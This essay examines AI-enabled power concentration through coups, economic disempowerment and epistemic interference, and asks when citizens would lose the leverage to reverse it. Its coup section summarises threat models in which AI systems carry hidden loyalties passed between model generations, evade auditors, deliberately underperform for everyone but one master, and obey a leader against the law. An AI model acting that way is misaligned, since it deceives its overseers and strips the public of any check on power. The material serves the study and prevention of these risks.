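# Public awareness of AI power concentration, and what citizens can do before it becomes irreversible

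## What is AI power concentration?

AI power concentration is a large and lasting shift of economic, political or military power to a few people or organisations through their control of artificial intelligence. These might be executives of a company that builds AI, officials of a government that deploys it, or a single head of state. Citizens have usually pushed for control of a technology after its harms became visible, but by then a shift of this kind could leave them with little leverage.

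Some concentration is ordinary. Companies win large market shares, rich people fund campaigns, industries lobby. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for an organisation that gives career advice, the researcher Rose Hadshar starts from this baseline. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men hold around $1 trillion between them. Yet a good deal of power remains spread out: more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. (Walmart, the largest by revenue, takes in about 0.6%.)

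In extreme AI power concentration, a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for it. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

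Extreme concentration of power differs from the familiar kind mainly in how entrenched it is. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, courts ruled in 2024 and 2025 that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising, and the US Department of Justice asked for remedies that included a sale of the company's Chrome browser. Google was powerful, but others could still take it to court and win.

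The market for AI hardware is also concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. These shares do not amount to extreme power concentration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly requires anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

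### Three routes to the extreme kind

80,000 Hours offers three such explanations: power grabs, economic forces, and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening.

An AI-enabled power grab is the use of AI to seize control of a government or other institution in violation of its rules. Coups still happen, but almost never in mature democracies, because a coup needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who in those countries mostly stay loyal to the constitution. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what would happen once AI could replace those people. It identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

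Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can deliberately delay carrying out orders. Machines that are openly loyal to one leader remove that check, and they can be built without anyone planning a coup. In the report's example, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots would follow some illegal orders. This is hard to prevent because a head of state often does have legitimate authority over the armed forces, so a demand for obedient machines can sound proper.

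A secretly loyal system would work like a spy, appearing to serve an institution while advancing someone else's interests. The report traces how this could spread:

1. The chief executive of an AI company replaces its engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions.
2. He tells those systems to give the next generation a hidden loyalty to him.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor.
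4. A military eventually buys the descendants, tests them, finds nothing wrong and deploys them.

Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, though in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to detect. Detection methods should also improve, but outside auditors may be unable to use them, because they may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting or no access to its training data.

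A small group could also gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. The number of leading AI projects could shrink because costs rise, governments merge projects for security, or one project automates its own research and gets far ahead of the others. Fewer people within the leading project could have access too. Executives might withhold dangerous capabilities from staff while keeping them for themselves, and automation would remove the researchers who now need to use the models. Those who still had access could use the AI to design weapons, plan strategy or break into military systems. They might not need to control a whole army to seize power. As examples, 80,000 Hours cites the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten who carried out Ghana's coup of 1981.

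Each of these makes the others easier. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI can give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else's tools will detect, and a system with such loyalties can perform badly for everyone except the person it serves. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a short companion to the report, compares the danger to an AI takeover, in which a system seizes power for its own aims. In an AI-enabled coup, the system follows orders and a small group gains the power.

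The report stressed that all of this required AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. That gap has since narrowed somewhat. By June 2026, AI could find a huge range of vulnerabilities in important software, as the researcher Ajeya Cotra noted (Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*). But AI systems' loyalties, open or secret, pose little danger of a coup until governments and armies hand over real work to AI.

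AI could concentrate power through the economy without anyone plotting to seize it. Elected governments serve their citizens partly out of duty and partly because healthy people work more and pay more tax. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have stayed in line with human interests only because economies and states needed people to take part. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care what anyone else wanted, and citizens would have less to bargain with. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and 80,000 Hours suggests that a similar share could one day pay for AI labour instead.

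In a more radical version, one company or country grows until it is richer than the rest of the world combined. It would have to begin with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and avoid internal conflict. It would take much less to weaken a government's motives. 80,000 Hours calls its economic scenarios "quite speculative", which seems right for this one.

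Elections could continue while power concentrates. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes voters who choose the candidate who promises the nicest material benefits and are content because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment out of public view. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, warn that growing concentration of wealth and power may leave only the façade of democracy.

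People who saw either process coming would have every reason to stop it, but the third route, which 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference, could make it harder for them to understand what is happening. Companies and officials could interfere deliberately, by concealing what their systems can do or by tailoring lobbying campaigns to each legislator. Interference could also be unintended, if events move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow, or if people who rely on AI advisers absorb an accidental bias towards the companies that built them. 80,000 Hours describes this as the least studied of its three routes and doubts that it could produce extreme concentration alone. Human defences against persuasion may already be good, and AI may not get far past them. Still, this route is the most relevant to public awareness because it affects awareness directly.

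The routes reinforce each other. Wealth buys political influence, influence makes a power grab easier, and control of a government or a leading company brings more wealth and more say over what people hear.

Estimates of the risk of extreme power concentration are rough. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, forum author nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and reliably does what its operators intend. The figure rests on gut estimates, some fed through a simple model, so the ranking of dangers is more useful than the total. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company growing too powerful and stop it.

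Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts rated power centralisation among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. On average, they estimated a more than 10% chance that it would have catastrophic results within five years, even with practical safeguards in place. But the survey's definition of "catastrophic" covered outcomes as different as authoritarian lock-in and a loss of more than $100 billion, so the percentage is not an estimate of the most extreme outcomes alone.

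### The view that it is already here

The AI Now Institute argues that talk of hypothetical futures draws attention away from the power a few corporations already hold. In *Artificial Power* (2025), it notes that start-ups seemed ready to disrupt the market in 2023, but two years later the main players were Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google). The institute thinks this was predictable because the field had settled on the idea that bigger models are better, and the established companies owned the data, the computing power and the routes to customers.

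It also draws on more than a decade of automated decisions in banking, hiring and criminal justice. It argues that these systems give more power to whoever deploys them. The people affected often do not know the system exists, and cannot contest its decisions if they do. This can happen even if AI never becomes superhuman or works well.

Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, fears that a few firms will control the software agents that book, buy and choose on people's behalf. The concern also extends to governments. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) traces six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and finds features that serve authoritarian ends under very different regimes. These include the reuse of administrative data for policing and political punishment, and formal human oversight that fails because staff do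 not follow it.

AI Now called the industry's power "vastly inflated", citing a $5 billion loss at OpenAI and an absence of profitable uses, and expected the bubble to burst. This part of its case is less convincing now because, as Colville observes, AI agents had become a mass-market product by November 2026. Its claim about market structure still holds and is, if anything, stronger as a result.

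AI Now and 80,000 Hours can both be right about the facts, but they disagree about which remedies will keep working. AI Now puts its hopes in antitrust law, regulation and, above all, organised workers, who can force employers to bargain over how they use AI. Workers have that power only while employers need them, and under the economic route to power concentration, employers would no longer need them.

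### The view that power will stay spread

80,000 Hours itself sets out several of the sceptics' arguments against the extreme scenarios. AI might hit a ceiling in the abilities that matter most, such as persuasion or AI research. Automated research might speed progress up only modestly, so that no developer gets far ahead. And people who hold power today, including voters, journalists and rival politicians, will fight to keep it if they can tell what is going on.

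The best evidence for sceptics of AI power concentration is the close competition between leading companies. Cotra, who worries about concentration, grants that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years. But she argues that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in ability, and a small lead at the wrong moment could put one company too far ahead for the others to catch up. Whether that happens depends on how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research, which nobody can yet tell from how close the companies are now.

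A second hope is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. pgasawa's *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* summarises the argument that free models create competition, which keeps the big laboratories from consolidating their hold. An essay on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, counters that open weights spread the models but not the hardware, since anyone who runs AI at scale still needs the same few suppliers of chips and data centres. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) adds that AI systems are growing larger and more centralised, unlike the computers of the 1970s, and that closed models face increasing restrictions. Open weights help a small firm or a university that wants a capable model, but they offer much less protection against someone who can run millions of copies.

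The remaining sceptical argument rests on existing law. The Google rulings show that courts can act against very large companies, and the low estimate for company-led takeovers also assumes that the state can restrain them. But the newest commitments are weak. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) notes that the pledge AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Law is also a poor safeguard against the head of the government that enforces it, and most of the risk that nonplus describes involves a head of government. The sceptical case is therefore much stronger for a takeover by a company acting alone than for one by a state, or by a state and a company together.

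### Knowing, worrying and acting

80,000 Hours advises most people just to keep the risk in mind, because the world is more likely to avoid it "if reasonable people are aware of this risk and want to prevent it". Public opinion involves more than awareness, and it helps to distinguish four parts of it. *Awareness* is knowing that an issue exists and roughly what it is. *Concern* is saying, when asked, that the issue is worrying. *Salience* is how much the issue matters to people compared with others when they vote, or when they name important issues without prompting. *Engagement* is acting on the issue by voting, organising, protesting, testifying or taking part in a public body.

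A nurse, for example, might have read several articles about the AI companies and be able to explain that three firms control most of the computing power. When a pollster asks her to name the country's most important problems, she says rents and hospital staffing, and those two issues decide her vote. Later in the call, the pollster asks whether the three firms' control of computing power worries her, and she answers "very much". She has never written to a representative about AI or gone to a meeting about it. She is aware of AI power concentration and concerned about it, but the issue has little salience for her and she has not engaged with it.

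## When would it be too late for citizens to reverse it?

If the nurse did decide to act, her chances would depend on how much leverage she and people like her still had. Public leverage is anything citizens can withhold or use to make the powerful listen. The nurse can vote against a government, go on strike or stop buying a company's products, and a soldier can disobey an order. A loss of power is irreversible once the people who lost out cannot undo it by any means they still have, so citizens can reverse it only while they have enough leverage.

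In most real cases, reversibility is a matter of degree. A court can break up a monopoly decades after it formed, as with Standard Oil. A country can vote out an aspiring autocrat and still live for years with the judges he appointed. People who had no jobs to strike from, lived on government payments and faced an automated police force would have far fewer ways to reverse a concentration of power.

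### What citizens can withhold

A strike works because the employer loses output that nobody else can supply at short notice. AI could weaken strikes well before it can do every job, because the employer only has to keep running for longer than the strikers can manage without pay. Software that does half the work badly may be enough for that. The same applies to a general strike against a government, which would have to keep ports and power stations running.

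Boycotts work only if customers have money and somewhere else to spend it. If wages shrink, households have less spending to withhold, and a company that sells mainly to other companies and to governments would lose little revenue from a boycott. Kulveit and colleagues list consumer choice and voting among the explicit forms of control that AI could weaken as it replaces human labour.

Taxpayers have leverage because the government needs their money, even though they seldom refuse to pay and employers in many countries deduct tax before workers are paid. The government would need their money less as AI companies supplied more of its revenue. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, those companies supply most US federal tax revenue by 2032.

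Soldiers and officials have the most direct leverage because they carry out the orders. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson describes a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back. Discontent had spread through much of society, the soldiers belonged to that society, and the country could not function without everyone else's cooperation.

Machines loyal to one leader would remove the check that human soldiers provide, and programming them to stay neutral would not fully restore it. Davidson imagines an automated army in which 10% of the systems are secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% stand aside in any constitutional crisis. The 10% would be enough to seize power because nobody would stop them. Human soldiers who stay neutral at first may still change their minds when they see who is protesting.

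Voting power seems more durable, since a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. But elections come only every few years, and 80,000 Hours warns that AI could advance too fast for elections to have much influence. Winning an election also matters only if the loser leaves office and officials obey the winner.

### Evidence that refusal works

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, once doubted that unarmed movements could do better than armed ones, and tested the question with Maria Stephan. As Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) recounts, they collected 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a regime and had at least 1,000 participants. They counted a campaign as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter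 of the armed ones. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) extended the count to 565 completed campaigns up to 2019 and found similar success rates, 51% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for armed ones.

Chenoweth argues that unarmed movements are larger than armed ones and draw on more parts of society, so they have more ways to win over the people a ruler relies on. In Belgrade in 2000, police outside the presidential palace ignored an order to fire on crowds who wanted Slobodan Milošević gone. When asked why, some said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd.

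Activists often quote this research's finding that governments almost always gave way once 3.5% of the population took part in a movement's peak event. In the United States, that would be nearly 12 million people. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) calls it a tendency rather than a law. Most successful movements never reached 3.5%, and a movement in Bahrain failed even though more than 6% of the population had joined.

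Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful, winning 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% since 2010. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90% of movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed the movements themselves, because average peak participation had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%, and organisers relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes.

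By 2025 Chenoweth was giving more weight to the role of security forces, who now defect less often. According to Harvard Magazine, governments have learned to purge officers whose loyalty they doubt, train soldiers not to sympathize with crowds, and borrow troops from abroad, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia. Automated forces would reduce defections much further, since robots have no family ties to protesters.

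In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed Chenoweth and Stephan's work and found misreported results and estimates that shifted with modest changes to the model. They conclude that the data gives no clear basis for thinking nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones. This matters a great deal to an activist choosing a method, but less to the argument about leverage, which relies only on the weaker claim that rulers depend on other people's cooperation.

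The success rates cannot establish even that much, since soldiers may desert a ruler because he is already losing, and crowds may grow for the same reason. The Belgrade police gave better evidence when they explained why they held their fire.

### How often democracies recover

Toppling a government is drastic, and citizens more often face an elected leader who weakens courts, newspapers and elections a little at a time. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy around the world, published a brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg in January 2025. They counted 99 episodes between 1900 and 2023 in which a democracy began to slide towards autocracy. Democracy broke down in about 80% of these episodes. Only nine stopped before that point.

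Breakdown was often temporary, however. In 46% of all episodes, democracy collapsed and then recovered, which V-Dem calls a U-turn. Countries that recovered halted and reversed the decline within four to six years of its start on average, or roughly one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy had returned to its previous level after a decline that lasted more than a decade.

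Countries still under autocratic rule after ten years may have had weaker courts or more popular strongmen from the start, which would have made recovery hard however early their citizens acted. Ten years therefore shouldn't be treated as a fixed deadline. Still, the pattern is consistent with rulers using their time in office to dismantle the ways they could be removed.

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, doubt that many of the recoveries are real. They found that before 1994, about 82% of countries that returned to democracy stayed at that level for five years. Since then, only Mali and Malawi have done so, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

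Part of the reason is that the old government's appointees and powers outlast it. Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but the Constitutional Tribunal, which it had filled with loyalists, obstructed the next government's attempt to free the public media from political control. New leaders may also want to keep the powers they inherit. Maithripala Sirisena won Sri Lanka's presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit the office, and three years later he tried to install his autocratic predecessor as prime minister. A reforming government that inherited automated surveillance would face a similar temptation.

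V-Dem's brief had named Zambia as a recent recovery, but *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, March 2026) used it to illustrate how fragile U-turns can be. The report found 44 countries moving towards autocracy and 18 towards democracy, and ten of those 18 were U-turns. Bianchi and colleagues' caution looks justified, since citizens often win an election without regaining everything they lost.

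### Oil states

In all these cases rulers still needed a working population. Oil states are closer to what AI might create, because a government funded by oil needs its taxpayers less. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an analogy. Michael Ross of the University of California, Los Angeles, and other researchers have argued that oil helps autocrats survive. It lets them keep taxes low and buy support, so authoritarian countries with a lot of oil are less likely to become democracies.

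Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, finding no sign that resource wealth held democracy back. They followed each country over time, with data from 1800 to 2006. Most earlier studies had compared countries with one another, but an oil state may be autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Of 53 resource-reliant states, Haber and Menaldo judged that 45 had either benefited politically or felt no effect.

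Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democracies more than twice as often, and five times as often when the comparison included only producers with at least $500 of oil income per person. Haber and Menaldo had no control group for the 45 states. The oil states became slightly more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress.

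Andersen and Ross attribute the timing to a change in who got the money. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and the money went to the rulers. I would be cautious about a pattern from a single quarter-century, but their account is more convincing because it explains why the pattern is missing from the older data.

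With AI, too, it matters who receives the revenue. AI profits now go to companies. If governments tax those profits heavily to support people who have lost their wages, which is the obvious remedy, they will also gain the kind of income that made the rulers of oil states independent of their citizens.

The comparison with oil could overstate or understate the danger from AI. Andersen and Ross studied whether autocracies became democracies, not whether democracies survive a windfall. Canada and the United States are on their list of long-standing oil producers, and Nord and colleagues rank Norway, another large producer, among the world's three most democratic countries. Strong institutions that predate the money can apparently withstand it. But oil replaced only taxpayers. Rulers with oil money still needed human police, soldiers and clerks, and AI might replace those too.

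### Losing power without a seizure

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence through ordinary competition, without anyone seizing power. A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI pressures its competitors to do the same, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. No single replacement looks like a loss of control. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies with few workers lobby for rules that favor automation, and as AI produces more of what people read and watch, letting machines make decisions comes to seem normal.

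Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may be getting richer. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even what they need. A population could spend years in relative disempowerment with little reason to object, and might have no bargaining power left by the time it became absolute.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, is sceptical that all humans would be disempowered. It grants that wages could disappear, but argues that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human, and that governments could tax anything AI systems earned. It also argues that the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to prevent their own disempowerment, and truthful AI advisers to warn them of it. The author guesses that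 if AI does what its operators intend, the disempowerment of all humans is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among a few.

These are good objections to the claim that all humans would lose control, but they give ordinary citizens little reassurance. Even according to the notes, market forces could disempower most people while a small elite stayed in power. Owning shares would help only shareholders, and only while the state protected their property. People who lived entirely on dividends could not rebuild lost savings from wages, as workers can.

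Another criticism is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). A financial crash, a war or a public backlash could interrupt that progress and give people more time.

Waiting makes sense only if citizens will still have leverage when they act. The most important objection to acting early is that if power concentrates slowly, most of the work could come later. According to the notes, people will understand the process better as it unfolds and will have better AI to help them respond.

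### A worked example

Whether citizens can act in time depends on how long the public takes to notice that it is losing leverage, how long legislators then take to pass a law that stops the loss, and how long the leverage lasts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that once AI starts to replace workers on a large scale, the public takes three to eight years to notice, legislators then take two to six years to act, and leverage lasts five to thirty years.

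| Case | Years until the public notices | Years to legislate | Total | Years until leverage is gone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 5 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 3 years to spare |
| Public notices late | 8 | 4 | 12 | 12 | Nothing to spare |
| Legislators are slow | 5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 1 year to spare |
| Leverage goes early | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 years too late |
| Leverage lasts | 5 | 4 | 9 | 30 | 21 years to spare |

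Whether citizens can reverse it in time depends on how long their leverage lasts. The fastest response takes five years and the slowest takes fourteen. Even the fastest would use all the available time if leverage lasted five years, while the slowest would leave sixteen years if it lasted thirty. How quickly the public and legislators act changes the outcome only if leverage lasts for some period in between.

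Leverage has the widest range in this example because forecasts of automation vary so much. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it would automate all occupations by 2116.

The table also assumes that leverage stays at full strength until the day it vanishes. It would more likely fade, leaving campaigners able to achieve much less. In the middle case, suppose leverage falls in a straight line from full strength to zero over the 12 years, and work on the law slows in proportion. When the public notices, after five years, seven-twelfths of the leverage remains. It averages half of that over the next seven years, so campaigners get the equivalent of about two years at full strength, and the law never passes because it needs four.

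The law could pass only if the public noticed within just over two years. This is a severe form of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change only while its effects are still unknown. A modest early law could slow the decline, for instance by requiring human officers in the police and the army.

### Votes and courts

One objection to this argument is that legal rights do not depend on the value of anyone's labour. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet they vote, and governments try to please them. A court can hear a claim from someone who has never had a job. Votes and courts have also contributed much to actual democratic recoveries. Voters removed Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil in 2022 and Law and Justice in Poland in 2023, and V-Dem considers an independent judiciary a key part of most such recoveries.

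Citizens would still have some leverage even if their wages fell to zero. A country that still had honest elections and independent courts could use them to protect that leverage, if it acted early enough.

The reply leaves open who would enforce the results. In April 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously ordered the Trump administration to facilitate the return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had wrongly sent to a prison in El Salvador. Harvard Magazine reported that the administration at first appeared to ignore the order, though Abrego Garcia did eventually return. Bianchi and colleagues describe how Poland's Law and Justice party refused to recognise judges the previous government had appointed, even after a court had upheld their appointments.

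Courts have no armies, so they rely on officials and police to carry out their rulings, or on a government's fear of the consequences of open defiance. Pensioners also depend on police, clerks and soldiers who are mostly willing to obey the law. If AI systems took over those jobs, the effect of a vote or a ruling would depend on whom the systems obeyed when a court and a president gave opposite orders. Davidson told AXRP that under current US law it might be entirely legal to program military robots to follow the president alone.

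## Why do citizens usually react only after harm is visible?

With many technologies, the public has demanded laws after the damage was done. The United States, for example, tightened its drug laws in 1962 in response to thalidomide, a sedative that had harmed thousands of unborn children. With AI, voters could demand laws while they still have the leverage to get them, such as one that decides whom a military robot must obey when a court and a president give it opposite orders. Researchers have offered three main explanations for why the demand tends to come late: people learn about the harm too late, they give politicians little reward for preventing it, or powerful interests keep the issue out of politics.

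### Knowledge comes late

The Collingridge dilemma is the best-known account of how knowledge of a technology's harms comes late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could change its course fairly easily, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify interfering. By the time the harms are obvious, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

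A technology becomes harder to control as it spreads, because people build businesses and habits around it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, the benefits of an innovation are usually immediate and go to particular people, whereas the harms tend to be delayed, unexpected and shared by everyone. A government that wanted to restrict cars in 1900 would have upset a few manufacturers and some wealthy hobbyists. By 1960 it would have faced opposition from carmakers, oil companies, road builders and millions of families who could not get to work any other way. Those groups knew what they stood to lose, but most of the people who would later fall ill from exhaust fumes did not know that they would.

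Doubt about the harm also helps those who profit from the technology. The article describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on natural resources such as fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how much people can take without ruining the stock. Political pressure pushes officials to allow larger catches despite this doubt, so overfishing continues even where laws exist to prevent it. An AI company can similarly argue that nobody has shown its influence to be dangerous.

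Collingridge still saw ways to control technology, but in their 2018 review, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that researchers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. Since people cannot foresee most mistakes, he wanted them to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find and correct cheaply, and then to keep looking for them. He also advised keeping several options open, making systems less sensitive to error, managing entrenchment and making experts less dogmatic. For example, a system of many small units leaves society more choices than a few huge ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. By that standard the AI industry is developing badly, since so few companies control its computing power.

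Genus and Stirling also stress that Collingridge's aim was political. He wanted people whom established interests usually exclude to have more say over a technology's direction. He thought people could avoid the biggest mistakes without detailed knowledge of a new technology, if they knew enough about similar past decisions. This weakens the first half of the dilemma in the case of AI power concentration. People already know a good deal about what happens when one person commands an army that will obey any order, even though nobody can predict in detail what AI will do to politics.

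The dilemma has also been less severe in practice than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial democracies have had remarkable success with environmental and safety risks since the 1970s. In many of these cases, the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. As the article puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." A factory may use a process no regulator has seen before, but if it burns fuel, chemists can predict much of what will come out of the chimney. Regulators still tended to act late, and companies often defeated the first attempts at control. As pollution grew and cleaner methods became cheaper, the case for regulation became easier to win.

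Nuclear power and aviation succeeded for a different reason. Engineers could not reliably calculate the chance of a rare disaster in such complicated systems, but they could add layers of protection so that a single failure would not spread. The risk was also concentrated in fairly few places run by competent organisations, and people feared it enough to support precautions. The article puts the toll of Chernobyl, the worst civilian nuclear accident, at about 35 early deaths and 4,000 projected cancer deaths. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. Societies have also managed the risks of scientific research fairly well.

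AI power concentration has little in common with these successes. The article finds control hardest when the way a technology causes harm is newly discovered, when the risk depends heavily on how people and governments respond, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined set of capabilities. AI power concentration meets at least the last two conditions. How much power a company gains from its AI depends on what officials hand over to it, and no instrument records that change the way an air monitor records pollution.

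The article adds that regulating late and then catching up counts as success only if nature suffers no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. This condition matters even more for AI power concentration. City air gets cleaner when cars emit less, but citizens who lose the ability to remove a government cannot expect to regain it when they change their minds.

Still, late knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because people often fail to act on dangers they know about. In January 2005, experts called the weak levees of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". The state took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August (Healy and Malhotra, 2009, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*). In 2006, although engineers had learned nothing essential about the levees since the warning, California's voters approved $4.1 billion in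 bonds for flood control, with 64% in favour.

### Prevention earns little reward

The economist Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why voters might ignore freely available information. Learning about a policy takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election, so a sensible person may choose to stay uninformed, which economists call rational ignorance.

The nurse from the earlier example is choosing between two candidates (the numbers here are invented). One would pass a good law against AI power concentration, worth $2,000 to her, and the other would not. Her vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Even if reading about the subject were certain to switch her vote from the wrong candidate to the right one, her average gain would be $2,000 divided by 10 million, or a fiftieth of a cent. Ten hours of reading would cost her $250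 if she values her time at $25 an hour.

The reading is worth far more to her if she also votes for other people's benefit. Suppose the law is worth $2,000 to each of 330 million people, or $660 billion altogether. A one in 10 million chance of securing it is then worth $66,000. Even if she gives a stranger's dollar only 2% of the weight of her own, that chance is worth $1,320 to her. If the reading has a one in five chance of correcting her vote, it is worth $264, slightly more than it costs.

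People do seem to vote this way at least sometimes. The California bonds won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County and 56% in Orange County, although most of the money would protect neither. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) conclude from their surveys in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that Americans judge disaster policy mainly by whether it avoids suffering and spends public money wisely, and much less by their own exposure to disasters.

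But even a generous voter can't tell that ten hours of reading would be worthwhile until she knows the stakes are high, and she would learn that mainly from the reading. Pictures of a flooded city show her the stakes without the reading. Rational ignorance therefore helps explain why visible harm makes such a difference, even among people who care about others.

If voters pay little attention to prevention, politicians should get few votes for it. Healy and Malhotra tested this by combining the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of natural disaster damage and federal spending in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. Their model removed national swings and compared each county with itself over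 time, so a county that always flooded, or always voted Republican, would not distort the result.

| | Disaster relief | Disaster preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending per year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Effect on the vote for the president's party | Up 0.77 percentage points when spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person | None detected |
| Effect on later disaster damage | None detected | Each $1 prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle, and about $15 in all |

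By these estimates, a president's party could gain one extra vote for about every $27,000 spent on relief. It gained no votes from spending on preparedness, which would have saved the public far more money. Spending an extra dollar per person on preparedness in the 2000 election cycle would have cost $291 million and left the country about $4 billion better off.

The $15 figure is uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from about $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, so the next project would achieve less if officials had already chosen the most urgent ones. But even at $3, preparedness would have been well worth the money, and voters still did not reward it.

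Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for this. Even projects that started and finished within a single presidential term earned no votes, so confusion over which president deserved credit for a slow project, such as a dam, did not seem to explain it. Voters also did not respond to the largest projects, or react more strongly to spending just before an election. The only explanation with some support was that voters reward money paid directly to individuals. Relief that went to communities, for instance to clear debris, won no votes. Preparedness money paid to individuals also seemed to win none, but it made up only 0.4% of preparedness spending, too little for a firm conclusion.

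This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent AI power concentration, because everyone would share the benefit and no voter would receive an individual payment for preventing a coup.

Interest in prevention can also fade soon after a disaster, a pattern political scientists call the issue-attention cycle. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

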